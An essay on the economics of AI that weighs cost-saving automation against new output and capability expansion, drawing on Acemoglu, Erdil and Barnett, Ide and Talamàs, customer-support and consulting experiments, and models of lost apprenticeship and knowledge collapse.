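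Acemoglu's estimate of the effect on GDP was larger, between 1.1 and 1.6% over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* That is still small compared with most forecasts. In *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, Maxwell Tabarrok objects mainly to what Acemoglu left out. Acemoglu lists new tasks as one way AI can raise productivity and says their effect could be larger than the savings on existing tasks, but his headline figure gives them no value. It also leaves out improvements to work that machines already do and faster scientific progress, which Acemoglu thought unlikely to matter much within ten years.

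The only new tasks Acemoglu puts numbers on are harmful ones, such as manipulative advertising. Using research on social media, Acemoglu suggests that these might raise GDP by 2% while making people 0.72% worse off. Tabarrok points out that Acemoglu gives no reason to expect more bad new tasks than good ones. Tabarrok also objects to assuming that results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would hold for a decade, and time has made that objection stronger. In a plain-language version of the estimate in Fortune (2024), Acemoglu did acknowledge that AI might soon do much more than 4.6% of tasks, or transform science and lead to products nobody had imagined.

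Tabarrok says Acemoglu's paper would be pretty good if its title promised only the cost savings from automation. That seems right. Acemoglu calculated the saved costs but left out the value of new output, so his total isn't evidence of whether new output will be small or large.

Acemoglu's view is closer to Brynjolfsson's than his low forecast suggests. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that in June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a gain of only about 0.55% over a decade, and thought that huge gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence. He thought the better route was AI that lets workers offer things they couldn't before, much as podcasts greatly expanded the demand for news. But he has told MIT that nobody yet knows where the new tasks will come from.

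Newer estimates of the savings are much higher. *AI Economics* reports that Anthropic's January 2026 estimate was 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. This fell to between 0.7 and 1.2 points after allowing for bottlenecks and tasks the AI fails at. Even the lowest of these figures is more than ten times Acemoglu's annual figure, although the comparison is inexact because Anthropic measures output per hour of labour. Anthropic doesn't apply the 23% discount, reasoning that people who already use AI for a task must find it worthwhile. Its calculation also starts from existing tasks, so it raises the estimate of savings but provides little evidence about new output.

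The economist Alex Imas, who keeps a running review called *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, wrote in March 2026 that revised national productivity figures showed signs of gains from AI. Syverson is more cautious. Even if the gains are real, national figures wouldn't show how much came from savings and how much from new output.

### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

Brynjolfsson also supports the argument with history, writing that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. The figure comes from an early version of *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which found that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers.

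Autor and colleagues counted new job titles, which are narrower than occupations. Census clerks use an index of about 30,000 detailed titles, and add one when enough people write in something that doesn't fit the existing ones. "Airplane designer" entered in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "sommelier" in 2010. People were already doing some of these jobs before the clerks listed them, so a new title can mean that a small specialty has grown. The census doesn't report how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that if half the titles within a broader occupation were new, half its workers held new titles. They call the result approximate.

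They then asked which inventions lead to new work, using a computer to compare the text of American patents with descriptions of what workers do and with the titles that describe what occupations produce. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine counted as automation because it resembled the tasks of mail handlers. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the work of nail technicians and counted as augmentation because it improved what they could sell. Occupations with more augmenting patents gained more new titles and more jobs. Automating patents produced no new titles and reduced employment. To check that growing occupations weren't simply attracting more patents, they used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later inventions, and the results held.

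This is good evidence that technologies which improve a product create more work for the people who make it. It is weaker evidence about value, because the study counts job titles and surplus depends on what buyers gain. A new drug can be worth a great deal while employing very few people. The method also compares occupations with one another, so it can miss effects that one occupation has on another. If tractors pushed people off farms and their children became computer engineers, the study would count the new titles under engineering and attribute none of them to the tractor. It therefore can't rule out the objection to the Daedalus story, that automation supplies the people who do the new work.

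The history since 1980 is also less encouraging for workers. Between 1940 and 1980, many new job titles were in middle-paid factory and clerical work. Since then, they have mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Autor and colleagues also find signs that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980, while augmentation has not raised it any more strongly than before. They warn that their measures are too crude to be sure.

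### If AI can do the new work too

All of this history comes from technologies that couldn't do the new jobs they created. Electric motors couldn't plan production, and aeroplanes couldn't design better aeroplanes. If an AI system invents a new kind of medical test, it might also be able to run the test, read the result and explain it to the patient. Autor and colleagues think automation may well have created new tasks for machines in the past, but they couldn't measure them. Brynjolfsson also warns that the past doesn't guarantee what will happen next, because the technologies now in development are different.

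This reply seriously weakens the prediction that new output will bring new jobs. It weakens the claim about value much less, because patients benefit from the test whether or not anyone is employed to run it. They may even benefit sooner, since nobody has to be trained first.

But it also makes replacement look better than *The Turing Trap* does. Daedalus's machines could do all the other Greeks' work, yet society still had only pots and carts because the machines couldn't invent things as Daedalus did. Machines that could replace Daedalus too would have invented new things, so the Greeks would have got new goods through automation.

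## The argument that replacing labour is the larger gain

People around the world earn more than $50 trillion a year in wages, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Labour is the economy's largest cost, so it seems natural to expect the largest gains from AI that does the work people already do.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for this view in detail in 2025, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Both have since left the group. According to the notes to the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil went on to co-found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. He therefore has a financial interest in the conclusion.

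Erdil and Barnett were arguing against the heads of AI companies, not Brynjolfsson. These executives tend to expect most of AI's benefits to come from research and development (R&D). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks of curing all diseases, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that AI's effect on science may "surpass everything else". Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that only automated R&D would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they deny that research would be AI's most valuable use.

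### Where growth has come from

Their first premise is that research explains less of economic growth than people assume. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett divide that growth up roughly as follows, using official estimates for private research and a 2023 paper by Fieldhouse and Mertens for public research:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Share |
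|---|---|---|
| Private R&D | 0.2 | 10% |
| Public R&D | 0.2 | 10% |
| More capital per worker | about 0.95 | 50% |
| Everything else, including better management, learning by doing and the spread of know-how | about 0.55 | 30% |

The US invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D, the same five-to-one ratio as their contributions to growth.

The second premise concerns output elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which output rises when one input grows by 1% and the others stay the same. For labour in the US it is about 0.6, so 10% more labour gives about 6% more output. Erdil and Barnett think the elasticity for research is around a fifth of that, or about 0.12, so 10% more research effort gives about 1.2% more output. They also consider a higher estimate of 0.3, based on work by Bloom and colleagues (2020), which would raise the gain to 3%.

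Third, the US spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on researchers' labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that anyone who wants to create the most economic value should automate whatever earns the most money today. The much larger economy could then reinvest its output, and they think growth might become ten or more times faster than it is now.

The argument's last economic premise is that a firm keeps only a small part of the benefit of its own research, because other firms learn from it, so firms will mostly buy AI for other purposes. This is a good reason to expect AI companies to earn most of their revenue outside research, but not to think that research is worth less. If most of the benefit of a discovery goes to outsiders, firms will put less AI into research than would be best for society.

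### Extra labour and saved wages

None of these figures measures the saving from drop-in replacement. The elasticity of 0.6 describes an economy that gets more labour. Suppose AI takes over a tenth of all work. If the people who used to do it find equally productive jobs, the economy has 10% more labour and produces more. If they stay unemployed, the amount of work done and the economy's output stay the same.

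Even if AI did all of today's work in the US for free, employers would save only the current wage bill, around 60% of GDP. Any larger gain has to include output that nobody produces now. If the elasticity of output with respect to labour is 0.6, ten times as much labour would make output about four times as large (10^0.6 ≈ 4), and three-quarters of that output would be new.

Erdil and Barnett could be right about broad automation even if Brynjolfsson is right that new output is worth more than savings. They expect the new output to come from a huge supply of general-purpose labour, while Brynjolfsson expects it to come from tools that let people do new things. But the extra labour has to go into making or inventing things that people still want. In Brynjolfsson's thought experiment about ancient Greece, four times as many pots would be worth much less than four times as much as the pots the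 Greeks already had.

The low figure for research isn't evidence against capability expansion in general either. Erdil and Barnett list the spread of know-how among the sources of growth outside R&D. AI may contribute to that spread without replacing anyone, for example by teaching a small manufacturer a technique its competitors already use.

### Whether AI is scarce or plentiful

The advice to automate whatever earns the most money is based on total earnings. When there isn't enough AI to do everything, it is better to compare what one more dollar of ordinary work would add with what one more dollar of research would.

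Suppose a hypothetical economy pays $2,000 for labour in general and $100 for research labour, and an AI system can add $10 worth of work to either. In ordinary jobs, that is 0.5% more labour, which raises output by 0.3%. In research, it is 10% more effort, which raises output by 1.2%. The gain from research is four times as large, or ten times if the research elasticity is 0.3.

Erdil and Barnett don't make this calculation, which is rough arithmetic from their figures. The $100 leaves out the laboratories and equipment that research also needs, and research can take years to produce a return, so its advantage is smaller than four to one. But the calculation still shows that a larger wage bill is not enough to make ordinary work the best place to use the next AI system.

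The advantage shrinks as AI adds more research. Each additional dollar yields

gain per dollar ∝ elasticity ÷ spending

so the two uses are equally good when spending on research is a fifth of spending on labour in general, because the elasticities are also one to five. Research effort would have to reach four times its present level for that to happen, or ten times on the higher estimate. After that, the best split puts most additional AI into ordinary work.

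If AI becomes plentiful enough to expand everything at once, the comparison depends on the total gain from each use. Ten times as much research effort would raise output by about a third, or double it on the higher estimate, whereas ten times as much labour would quadruple it.

Computing power may not stay scarce for long. In October 2026, Epoch AI's overview page *Economic impact of AI* estimated that chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models. Researchers earn a twentieth of American wages, as much as about eight million average workers. If each agent could do one such worker's share of the research, even the low estimate would be enough to quadruple American research effort, although the chips also have to serve the rest of the world.

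AI companies already have to divide scarce chips in a similar way. Amodei told Patel that a company that used all its computing power to train new models would have no revenue to buy more, while one that only served customers would soon fall behind. As a simplified example, he suggested splitting computing power about evenly between the two, because each additional dollar spent on training improves a model less than the previous dollar did.

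### What a medical scientist does all day

Erdil and Barnett's other main argument is that research will be harder to automate with AI than most jobs. They took the 14 tasks that O*NET, the US government's occupation database, lists for medical scientists. They judged whether each needed only abstract reasoning, by which they meant language, logic and mathematics, including writing code.

They judged that six of the 14 tasks passed: standardising drug doses, teaching, writing papers, writing grant applications, advising doctors and working with health departments on safety standards. The other eight included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes, but also planning and directing studies. Of the five tasks O*NET ranks as most important, only standardising doses passed. When they had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, it also classed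 much of the work as needing physical presence or complex computer use.

Erdil and Barnett therefore predict that AI will take over a large share of ordinary work in many industries before it can fully take over research. An AI that can plan a long project, coordinate with colleagues and run experiments could also do most office jobs. They expect several disruptive waves of automation over years or decades before AI transforms science. In a podcast for Epoch AI, they also discussed Moravec's paradox, the observation that practical skills can be harder for machines than formal reasoning.

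The task list is good evidence that AI can't yet do the whole job, but weaker evidence that it can't speed up discovery, because O*NET ranks tasks by their importance to the occupation rather than by how much they contribute to new treatments. The top-ranked task is following safety procedures with toxic materials, which every laboratory needs people to do but which doesn't lead to new drugs. A laboratory could keep its technicians and let AI choose the experiments. How much this would help depends on whether good ideas or laboratory work limits the pace of discovery.

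The test also sets a low bar for what AI can do, since it leaves out using a computer. Amodei told Patel that models' scores on OSWorld, a benchmark for using ordinary software, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in around 15 months. Some research needs no laboratory, such as mathematics, where AI has since solved major open problems.

### How the prediction looks in 2026

AI has not yet displaced a large share of ordinary workers. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no occupation in which the company's model Claude handles every task. He also found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, although employers had become slower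 to hire young people for such jobs.

AI is replacing some labour without job losses. In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor.

Expert analysis may be as easy to replace as routine office work. Jason Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with 35 when Furman ran it. Furman sees the council's future role as a separate and more important question. Cutting the staff to ten to produce the old reports would save money, but keeping all 35 and giving them the same AI might allow them to give the president advice that the old council had no time to prepare.

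So far, AI has made striking progress in some kinds of research before displacing ordinary workers on a large scale. That is closer to the order of events that Erdil and Barnett argued against. But they predicted what would happen before AI took over research completely, which it hasn't done, so they could still prove right.

### Benefits that the growth figures miss

Critics of the essay argued that official figures undercount what research does for the rest of the economy. When a factory buys a robot, statisticians record more capital per worker, but the robot exists only because someone invented it.

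In the standard model of economic growth, research that raises productivity also makes new equipment worth buying, and this investment raises output further. With a labour elasticity of 0.6, research that adds 0.4 percentage points to productivity growth eventually adds 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67 points, to growth in output per worker. Research would then account for roughly 35% of growth instead of 20%. A larger workforce also attracts investment, so the same correction applies to labour, and its elasticity would still be five times that of research.

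Erdil and Barnett accept that spillovers might be larger than the data suggest, but they doubt that research explains most productivity growth, because productivity varies between places and periods for many other reasons. They also point out that the higher elasticity of 0.3 already assumes that research explains all productivity growth, and is still only half the elasticity of labour. This is a good answer if AI is plentiful, but it helps their critics if AI is scarce, because at an elasticity of 0.3 a dollar of research is worth ten times a dollar of ordinary labour.

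A second criticism is that output is the wrong measure. If AI cured cancer, people would live longer, but GDP would mostly record sales of the drug, and hospitals might even earn less from treating the disease. Amodei similarly told Patel that cures would create an enormous consumer surplus whether drug companies or AI companies made the profit.

Barnett replied that their claim is about how much output grows, and that they never said technological progress matters less than other things. This defends the argument but makes it much narrower. If value means surplus, a small rise in measured output from medical research could be worth more than a large rise from cheaper office work.

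The reply's stronger point is that medical progress needs much more than research. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to speed up medicine mainly by automating other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments rely on. Amodei's own account of how a cure reaches patients gives this some support. After the discovery, someone still has to manufacture the drug and get it through the regulators, and even the Covid vaccine took about a year and a half to reach everyone.

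### AI that improves AI

The most serious objection is that research on AI may differ from other research. If AI systems could design better AI systems, those could in turn do better research, and past growth figures would be a poor guide to the result. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl quote a thought experiment by Jones in which AI augments or even replaces people in innovation, and growth rises to perhaps 10% a year, though they stress that Jones wasn't predicting this.

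Erdil and Barnett think such a loop would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only thing AI research needed. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. The elasticity of substitution between effort and computing power measures how far more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below one, the scarce input eventually limits progress. One estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If the same figure applied to AI research, and effort and chips were equally important, even infinite effort on a fixed stock of chips would make research only about five times as productive.

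They admit that nobody has a good estimate of this number for AI research. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell adds another possible limit. Millions of virtual researchers might struggle to divide up a problem and combine their results.

Critics give several reasons why AI research might nevertheless be automated early. AI researchers earn so much that replacing them could save money even while AI agents are expensive to run. Researchers can try many ideas and keep the few that work, so occasional mistakes matter less than they would in surgery. Few regulations require a person to do the job, and AI companies know the work better than any other kind.

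Erdil and Barnett also argued that automating parts of research, including much of the programming, had never led to a dramatic acceleration. That argument has weakened since they made it in early 2025. A year later, Amodei told Patel that he estimated coding models were speeding up work by 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. This is one executive's guess, but the increase matters more than the exact figures.

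Even if the feedback loop of AI improving AI works, much of its value may appear outside research. Better AI models are worth money because people use them for other things, including ordinary work. Automating AI research could therefore make broad automation possible, and it would then be hard to say which of the two produced the gain.

### Why better models might make replacement pay

Replacing workers on a large scale only pays if AI can do their jobs well enough. Many early attempts disappointed, but Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) explains why that might not last. Earlier machines left some tasks to people. If a machine does 99% of the work of making a widget, a worker who does the rest can make 100 times as many and may become more valuable. But AI companies look for the tasks each model fails at and train the next model on examples of them. Image generators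 once gave people the wrong number of fingers, and many users thought the flaw was inherent to the technology, but developers soon fixed it.

A small improvement in reliability can greatly change how much a company saves by replacing workers. Suppose settling a bill takes 20 steps on a computer, and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time settles only 36% of bills correctly, so a person has to check them all and the company saves little. At 99.5% per step, it settles 90% correctly. Amodei told Patel that one of the main things holding back deployment was that models could not use computers reliably enough.

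Patel was sceptical for another reason. Models might choose clips from a transcript at a seven-out-of-ten level, but they couldn't learn an employer's tastes over several months as a human editor does, so Patel still hired people. Amodei thought broader training and longer memory within a task might be enough without on-the-job learning, which developers had a good chance of solving within a year or two anyway.

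Amodei calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and expects start-ups either to help slow companies adopt it or to take their customers. He has since been less stark at times. In May 2026 he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill people's time and make them about ten times as productive. He also warned, according to Fortune (2026), that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that workers need time to make that adjustment. In June, Lichtenberg reports, he was again arguing that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, treats AI becoming a general substitute for labour only as a possibility.

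Anthropic's economists have modelled how widespread replacement might affect the economy. In their most extreme scenario for 2030, as described in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI does nearly a third of the economy's work, mostly by replacing people. GDP is 32% larger, unemployment is nearly 12%, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Workers as a group would earn roughly what they did when the economy was smaller (45% of 132 is about 59, compared with 60% of 100), and nearly all the gain would go to the owners of capital. The economists don't say how likely this scenario is.

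Amodei's argument supports Erdil and Barnett's premise that AI will be able to replace workers across the economy. It doesn't establish that replacement is the more valuable use, because companies can also use a more reliable model for work they could never afford to pay anyone to do. Amodei distinguishes companies that use AI to cut costs, by getting their present work done with a smaller staff, from those that keep their staff and produce more, and expects the market to lead to both.

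## Spreading what skilled workers know to other workers

A company that keeps its staff can use AI to pass on what its best people know. That knowledge usually spreads slowly because much of it is "tacit", meaning people can use it but can't fully explain it. Good customer-support agents ask more questions before diagnosing a problem, and they notice when a customer needs reassurance. A manual can include this advice, but it can't specify which question to ask next. New agents mostly learn that by working alongside experienced colleagues, who can only help so many people at once.

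Older software didn't help much with spreading skilled workers' knowledge, because programmers had to spell out every rule. AI models learn from examples, so they can pick up habits that nobody has put into words. A company can then run as many copies of the model as it has computing power for.

### A firm that passes hard problems upwards

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano modelled firms as a way to save experts' time. In his model, workers handle ordinary problems and pass only the hard ones to an expert. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to a simple version of this model.

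Each worker takes on one job, which contains a problem of unknown difficulty. A worker's knowledge, z, is the share of problems that the worker can solve alone. Every question takes up a fraction h of the expert's time, even if the expert doesn't know the answer. One expert can therefore support

n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z)) workers.

Suppose workers can solve 60% of problems, an expert can solve all of them, and answering each question takes a quarter of the expert's time. If ten workers each take on one problem, they get stuck on four on average, and helping with those takes all of the expert's time. Together, the eleven people solve ten problems, compared with an average of seven if they each worked alone.

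If the workers could solve 80% of problems, the same expert could support 20 of them, and they would finish 20 jobs. Better-trained workers are valuable in this model because they ask fewer questions, which lets the expert support more people.

### AI as a colleague and AI as an adviser

Ide and Talamàs compare two kinds of AI. Autonomous AI can do jobs by itself and can also answer workers' questions, whereas advice-only AI can just answer questions. In both cases, every AI agent can solve the same share of problems. They find the following effects on people's pay:

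| | Least knowledgeable people | People in between | Most knowledgeable people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous AI at the level of a worker** | Lose, unless the AI is above a certain level | Lose | Gain |
| **Autonomous AI at the level of an expert** | Gain | Lose | Gain |
| **Advice-only AI, if it is good enough for anyone to use** | Gain, and by more than from autonomous AI | Some lose | May gain or lose, but do worse than with autonomous AI |

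Total output is always higher with autonomous AI than with advice-only AI. Autonomous AI also raises people's total earnings, although many individuals earn less.

The earlier example shows why pay changes this way. In it, an AI agent can solve 80% of problems, and a finished job is worth $100. An autonomous agent rents for $80 because it can earn that much working alone. An expert who supervises 20 of these agents finishes jobs worth $2,000, pays $1,600 in rent and keeps $400. People who can solve 80% of problems themselves earned more before AI, but now earn only $80 because the AI does the same work at that price.

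A worker who can solve 60% of problems alone can solve 80% with advice from an AI agent. One agent can advise ten such workers, so each pays $8 of its rent and keeps $72. If the AI could only give advice, its rent would fall to zero, because computing power is plentiful in the model and would have no other use. The worker would then keep the full $80, but the expert would lose the 20 cheap assistants.

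Weak autonomous AI can also hurt the least knowledgeable workers because the best experts stop helping people and supervise AI instead. The remaining workers then have to take their questions to someone who knows less. Ide and Talamàs point to reports that junior analysts at investment banks now have less contact with senior partners, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

The result about total output depends on there always being more worthwhile work than people and machines can do. Advice-only AI leaves some computers idle, while autonomous AI expands capability by using them for jobs nobody had time for. Ide and Talamàs find that if the work runs out, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

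They also assume that firms have at most two layers, that questions don't take up too much of an expert's time, and that the best people still know more than the AI. If the AI can solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people lose too. An AI system that only matches ordinary workers in a rich country might match the experts in a poorer one, where it would push people out of problem-solving and into routine work. Nobody in the model learns, so it can't show what happens to the supply of experts.

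### Customer-support agents with an AI assistant

The best-known evidence on AI that only gives advice comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025). It studied 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company. An assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models read each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

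The company had few trainers and a limited budget, so it introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. About 1,600 agents eventually got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared changes in agents' work after they got the assistant with the work of agents who didn't have it at the time. Managers chose who got it first, so the rollout wasn't randomised, but a small pilot in which the company chose agents at random showed gains of a similar size.

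With the assistant, agents resolved an average of 2.3 problems an hour, up 15% from about two. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. New agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. The most skilled agents resolved no more problems than before, and their customer satisfaction and the share of problems they solved fell slightly.

Several findings suggest that the assistant passed on what the best agents did. Its developers had trained it on past chats and marked which ones came from top performers. After agents got the assistant, the less skilled ones changed their writing more than the top agents did, and the two groups' messages became more alike. Their similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. For comparison, a top agent's own messages from before and after getting the assistant scored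 0.67. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, since customers may also have asked about different things.

Outages gave more evidence about whether agents had learned from the assistant. When it was down, agents who had used it for a month were barely faster than before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had usually followed its suggestions, but not among those who had usually ignored them. This suggests that some agents did learn from the assistant, though the estimates are noisy because outages were rare and customers may have brought different problems during them.

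Most of the benefit to the company was a cost saving. If agents resolve 15% more problems an hour, the company needs about 13% fewer hours of work to resolve the same number. The share of problems that agents solved rose only 1.3 percentage points from 82%, too little to rule out chance. These results show little sign of capability expansion, though a company with a long queue of unanswered customers might use the same tool to help more of them.

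### Consultants doing data scientists' work

In 2024, the consulting firm BCG tested whether AI could help people do work they couldn't do without it (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024, *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*). BCG gave short data-science tasks to 480 of its consultants, half of whom could use GPT-4. As a benchmark, 44 data scientists did the tasks without AI.

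One task was to write code that cleaned and merged two sets of sales records. Consultants with GPT-4 scored 86% of the data scientists' average and finished about 10% faster than the data scientists. Consultants without GPT-4 scored 37% of that average. Among consultants who had never written code, GPT-4 raised the score from 29% of the data scientists' average to 84%.

The results were worse when the consultants had to predict football games and judge whether the predictions were good enough to invest in. GPT-4's answers tended to address the wrong goal when consultants pasted in the whole question, and those who used it were more likely to go wrong than those who didn't. Even so, it made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a suitable machine-learning method and apply it properly.

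The consultants don't seem to have kept any of the skill. On a test afterwards, those who had done the coding task scored no better on coding than those who hadn't. But they had spent only 90 minutes on the task and didn't know there would be a test. The support agents used their assistant for months and saw how customers reacted to each suggestion, which may be why some of them did learn.

BCG sells advice on adopting AI, and researchers from OpenAI helped run the experiment, so both had reasons to welcome a good result. The benchmark also leaves out data scientists using GPT-4, who might have done much better than those without it. A company would want to know how far the consultants were behind data scientists who had GPT-4. If a data scientist is available, giving the job to a consultant saves money at best.

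Newer experiments provide less evidence. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, 77% of the agents surveyed said the AI's suggestions made them faster, and about two-thirds said their service had improved. This fits the earlier finding that the assistant helped with speed more than quality, but the survey only measured agents' opinions, so it doesn't show whether newer tools help more.

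The bigger change is that AI can do more alone. Sack and colleagues designed their tasks so that GPT-4 couldn't finish them without a person. Today's models can do a coding task of that size unaided, so the consultant is much less necessary. The predictions about autonomous AI may now be a better guide to office work than the experiments with assistants, which mostly found that novices gained the most. Ide and Talamàs cite a study that already fits those predictions. It found that after ChatGPT came out, employers advertised fewer office jobs requiring little knowledge and more requiring a lot.

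### Users who can't check the answer

Most of the consultants had cleaned data before with other software, so they knew roughly what a correct result should look like, which many novices don't. Sack and colleagues warn that people without this knowledge won't notice even obvious mistakes. When both groups used GPT-4, consultants with moderate coding experience scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher than novices on all three tasks, including one that involved no coding. Sack and colleagues suspect that coding had taught the more experienced group to split a problem into parts and check each one.

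An AI tool may be worth using only if its user can check its answers. Suppose a correct analysis is worth $100, a wrong one costs $1,000, and the AI is right nine times out of ten. Someone who uses every answer loses $10 on average (0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $1,000). Someone who can spot and throw out four in five of the wrong answers gains $70 on average. But if only an expert can spot them, the expert's time is the bottleneck again, as in Garicano's model.

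Experts can learn little from a tool trained on their own work. The best support agents followed more of the suggestions over time, even though the quality of their chats fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these agents may have accepted adequate replies to save the effort of writing better ones.

The assistant helped agents most with problems they rarely saw. It shortened chats by about 15% on the topics an agent knew least and by 10% on the most familiar ones. So even a skilled worker may benefit from help with an unfamiliar problem, provided the AI has learned from someone who has dealt with it before.

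### If beginners never get the practice

The models and experiments so far assume a supply of experts. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) examines where the next experts will come from. Junior lawyers and bankers have long done routine work for modest pay partly because it let them learn from senior colleagues. If AI does the routine work, a firm saves money now, but fewer people learn the job.

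In Ide's model, firms automate more entry-level work than is good for society. A senior worker who replaces a junior with a machine saves the junior's wage but doesn't bear the loss from the junior learning less. Juniors would sometimes pay to keep the job for the training, but they can't offer enough because they have no savings and wages can't fall below zero.

Ide's formula for the loss of annual growth, in percentage points, is

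loss = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is normal growth in output per person, a is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over, and x is the share of growth that comes from people learning tacit knowledge from others. θ measures how much experts differ in skill. People spend T years as juniors and then T years as seniors. Ide sets g at 2%, x at 65%, θ at 0.5 and T at 20.

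If AI takes over 5% of entry-level tasks, annual growth falls by about 0.05 percentage points; at 30%, it falls by about 0.35. Ide combines this larger loss with an optimistic forecast that AI will raise productivity by 7%. The lost learning cancels that gain within 20 years and leaves output about 14% lower in 2100 than it would have been without AI.

These figures show how large the problem could be under certain assumptions, and Ide doesn't present them as a forecast. Ide leaves out any help that AI gives to innovation and assumes that juniors would have learned something useful from every task AI takes over. The result is also very sensitive to how much growth comes from learning from others. If that amount is half what Ide assumes, the loss in the 30% case drops from 0.35 points to about 0.08.

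Some evidence suggests that the underlying problem is real. Ide cites studies of surgical trainees who got less practice after senior surgeons started operating with robots. Ide also cites a study which found that employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13%, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. Other researchers have found that young workers gained from AI, so the question isn't settled.

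AI advice could replace some of the lost training. In an extension of the model, Ide finds that the advice helps people who failed to learn enough early on, but also gives juniors less reason to learn. The support agents' performance during outages is a reason for some optimism, because those who followed the advice did learn from it. But they were still handling real customers, and full automation would take that practice away.

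### If people stop adding to what everyone knows

Easy access to AI answers could also reduce how much knowledge people share with each other. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix one program, but may also post the solution online, where it helps thousands of others. If an AI system fixes the bug, the programmer may have nothing to post.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this problem in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. A good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. When people study their own case, they also add a little to shared general knowledge, but they ignore this benefit when deciding how hard to study because almost all of it goes to others. When AI gives them accurate advice about their own case, they study less and so add less to general knowledge.

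General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If X is the amount of general knowledge, E is what people add to it and D is how fast the world changes, then the next period's knowledge is given by

1/X(next) = 1/(X + E) + D

With D at 0.1, contributions of 5 a period keep knowledge at 5. If contributions fall to 1 and stay there, knowledge gradually falls to about 2.7. In the full model, knowledge can fall further because studying a case is less useful to someone with little general knowledge, so people study even less.

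Acemoglu and colleagues find that shared knowledge can disappear entirely if a 1% fall in the reward for learning makes people cut their effort by more than 4%. A community that starts with too little shared knowledge then loses all of it, and if the AI's advice is accurate enough, every community does, however much it knew at the start. When people react less strongly, knowledge survives but still shrinks as the advice improves. In both cases, given a technical condition on how much people already know about their own situation, improving the advice beyond a certain level of accuracy makes people worse off in the long run.

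Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that no one has measured how strongly people react. They add that people may spend the time they save on harder problems, which could increase what they share. Compulsory training, as in medicine, would also stop people from cutting their effort very far.

Two other assumptions in the model are easy to doubt. One is that advice about a particular case is worthless to someone with no general knowledge, but a patient can benefit from the right pill without knowing how it works. The model also assumes at first that AI adds no general knowledge, but chatbots often explain general principles and can help people find what others have already worked out.

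Acemoglu and colleagues relax the second assumption in two ways. First, they let AI help people pool what they know. Their conclusion still holds unless pooling improves quickly enough as the AI's advice gets better. Second, they let AI produce new knowledge itself, as it can in mathematics, where a computer can check the proofs. Shared knowledge then never falls to zero. More accurate advice still reduces it, but only because they hold the AI's contribution fixed. An AI system that gets better at giving advice may also get better at making discoveries, and shared knowledge could then rise.

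Hollis Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, so there are no older people to pass on what they know. The criticism is fair, but adding overlapping generations wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In Ide's model, which has them, tacit knowledge can still die out if firms automate so much that juniors rarely work with seniors.

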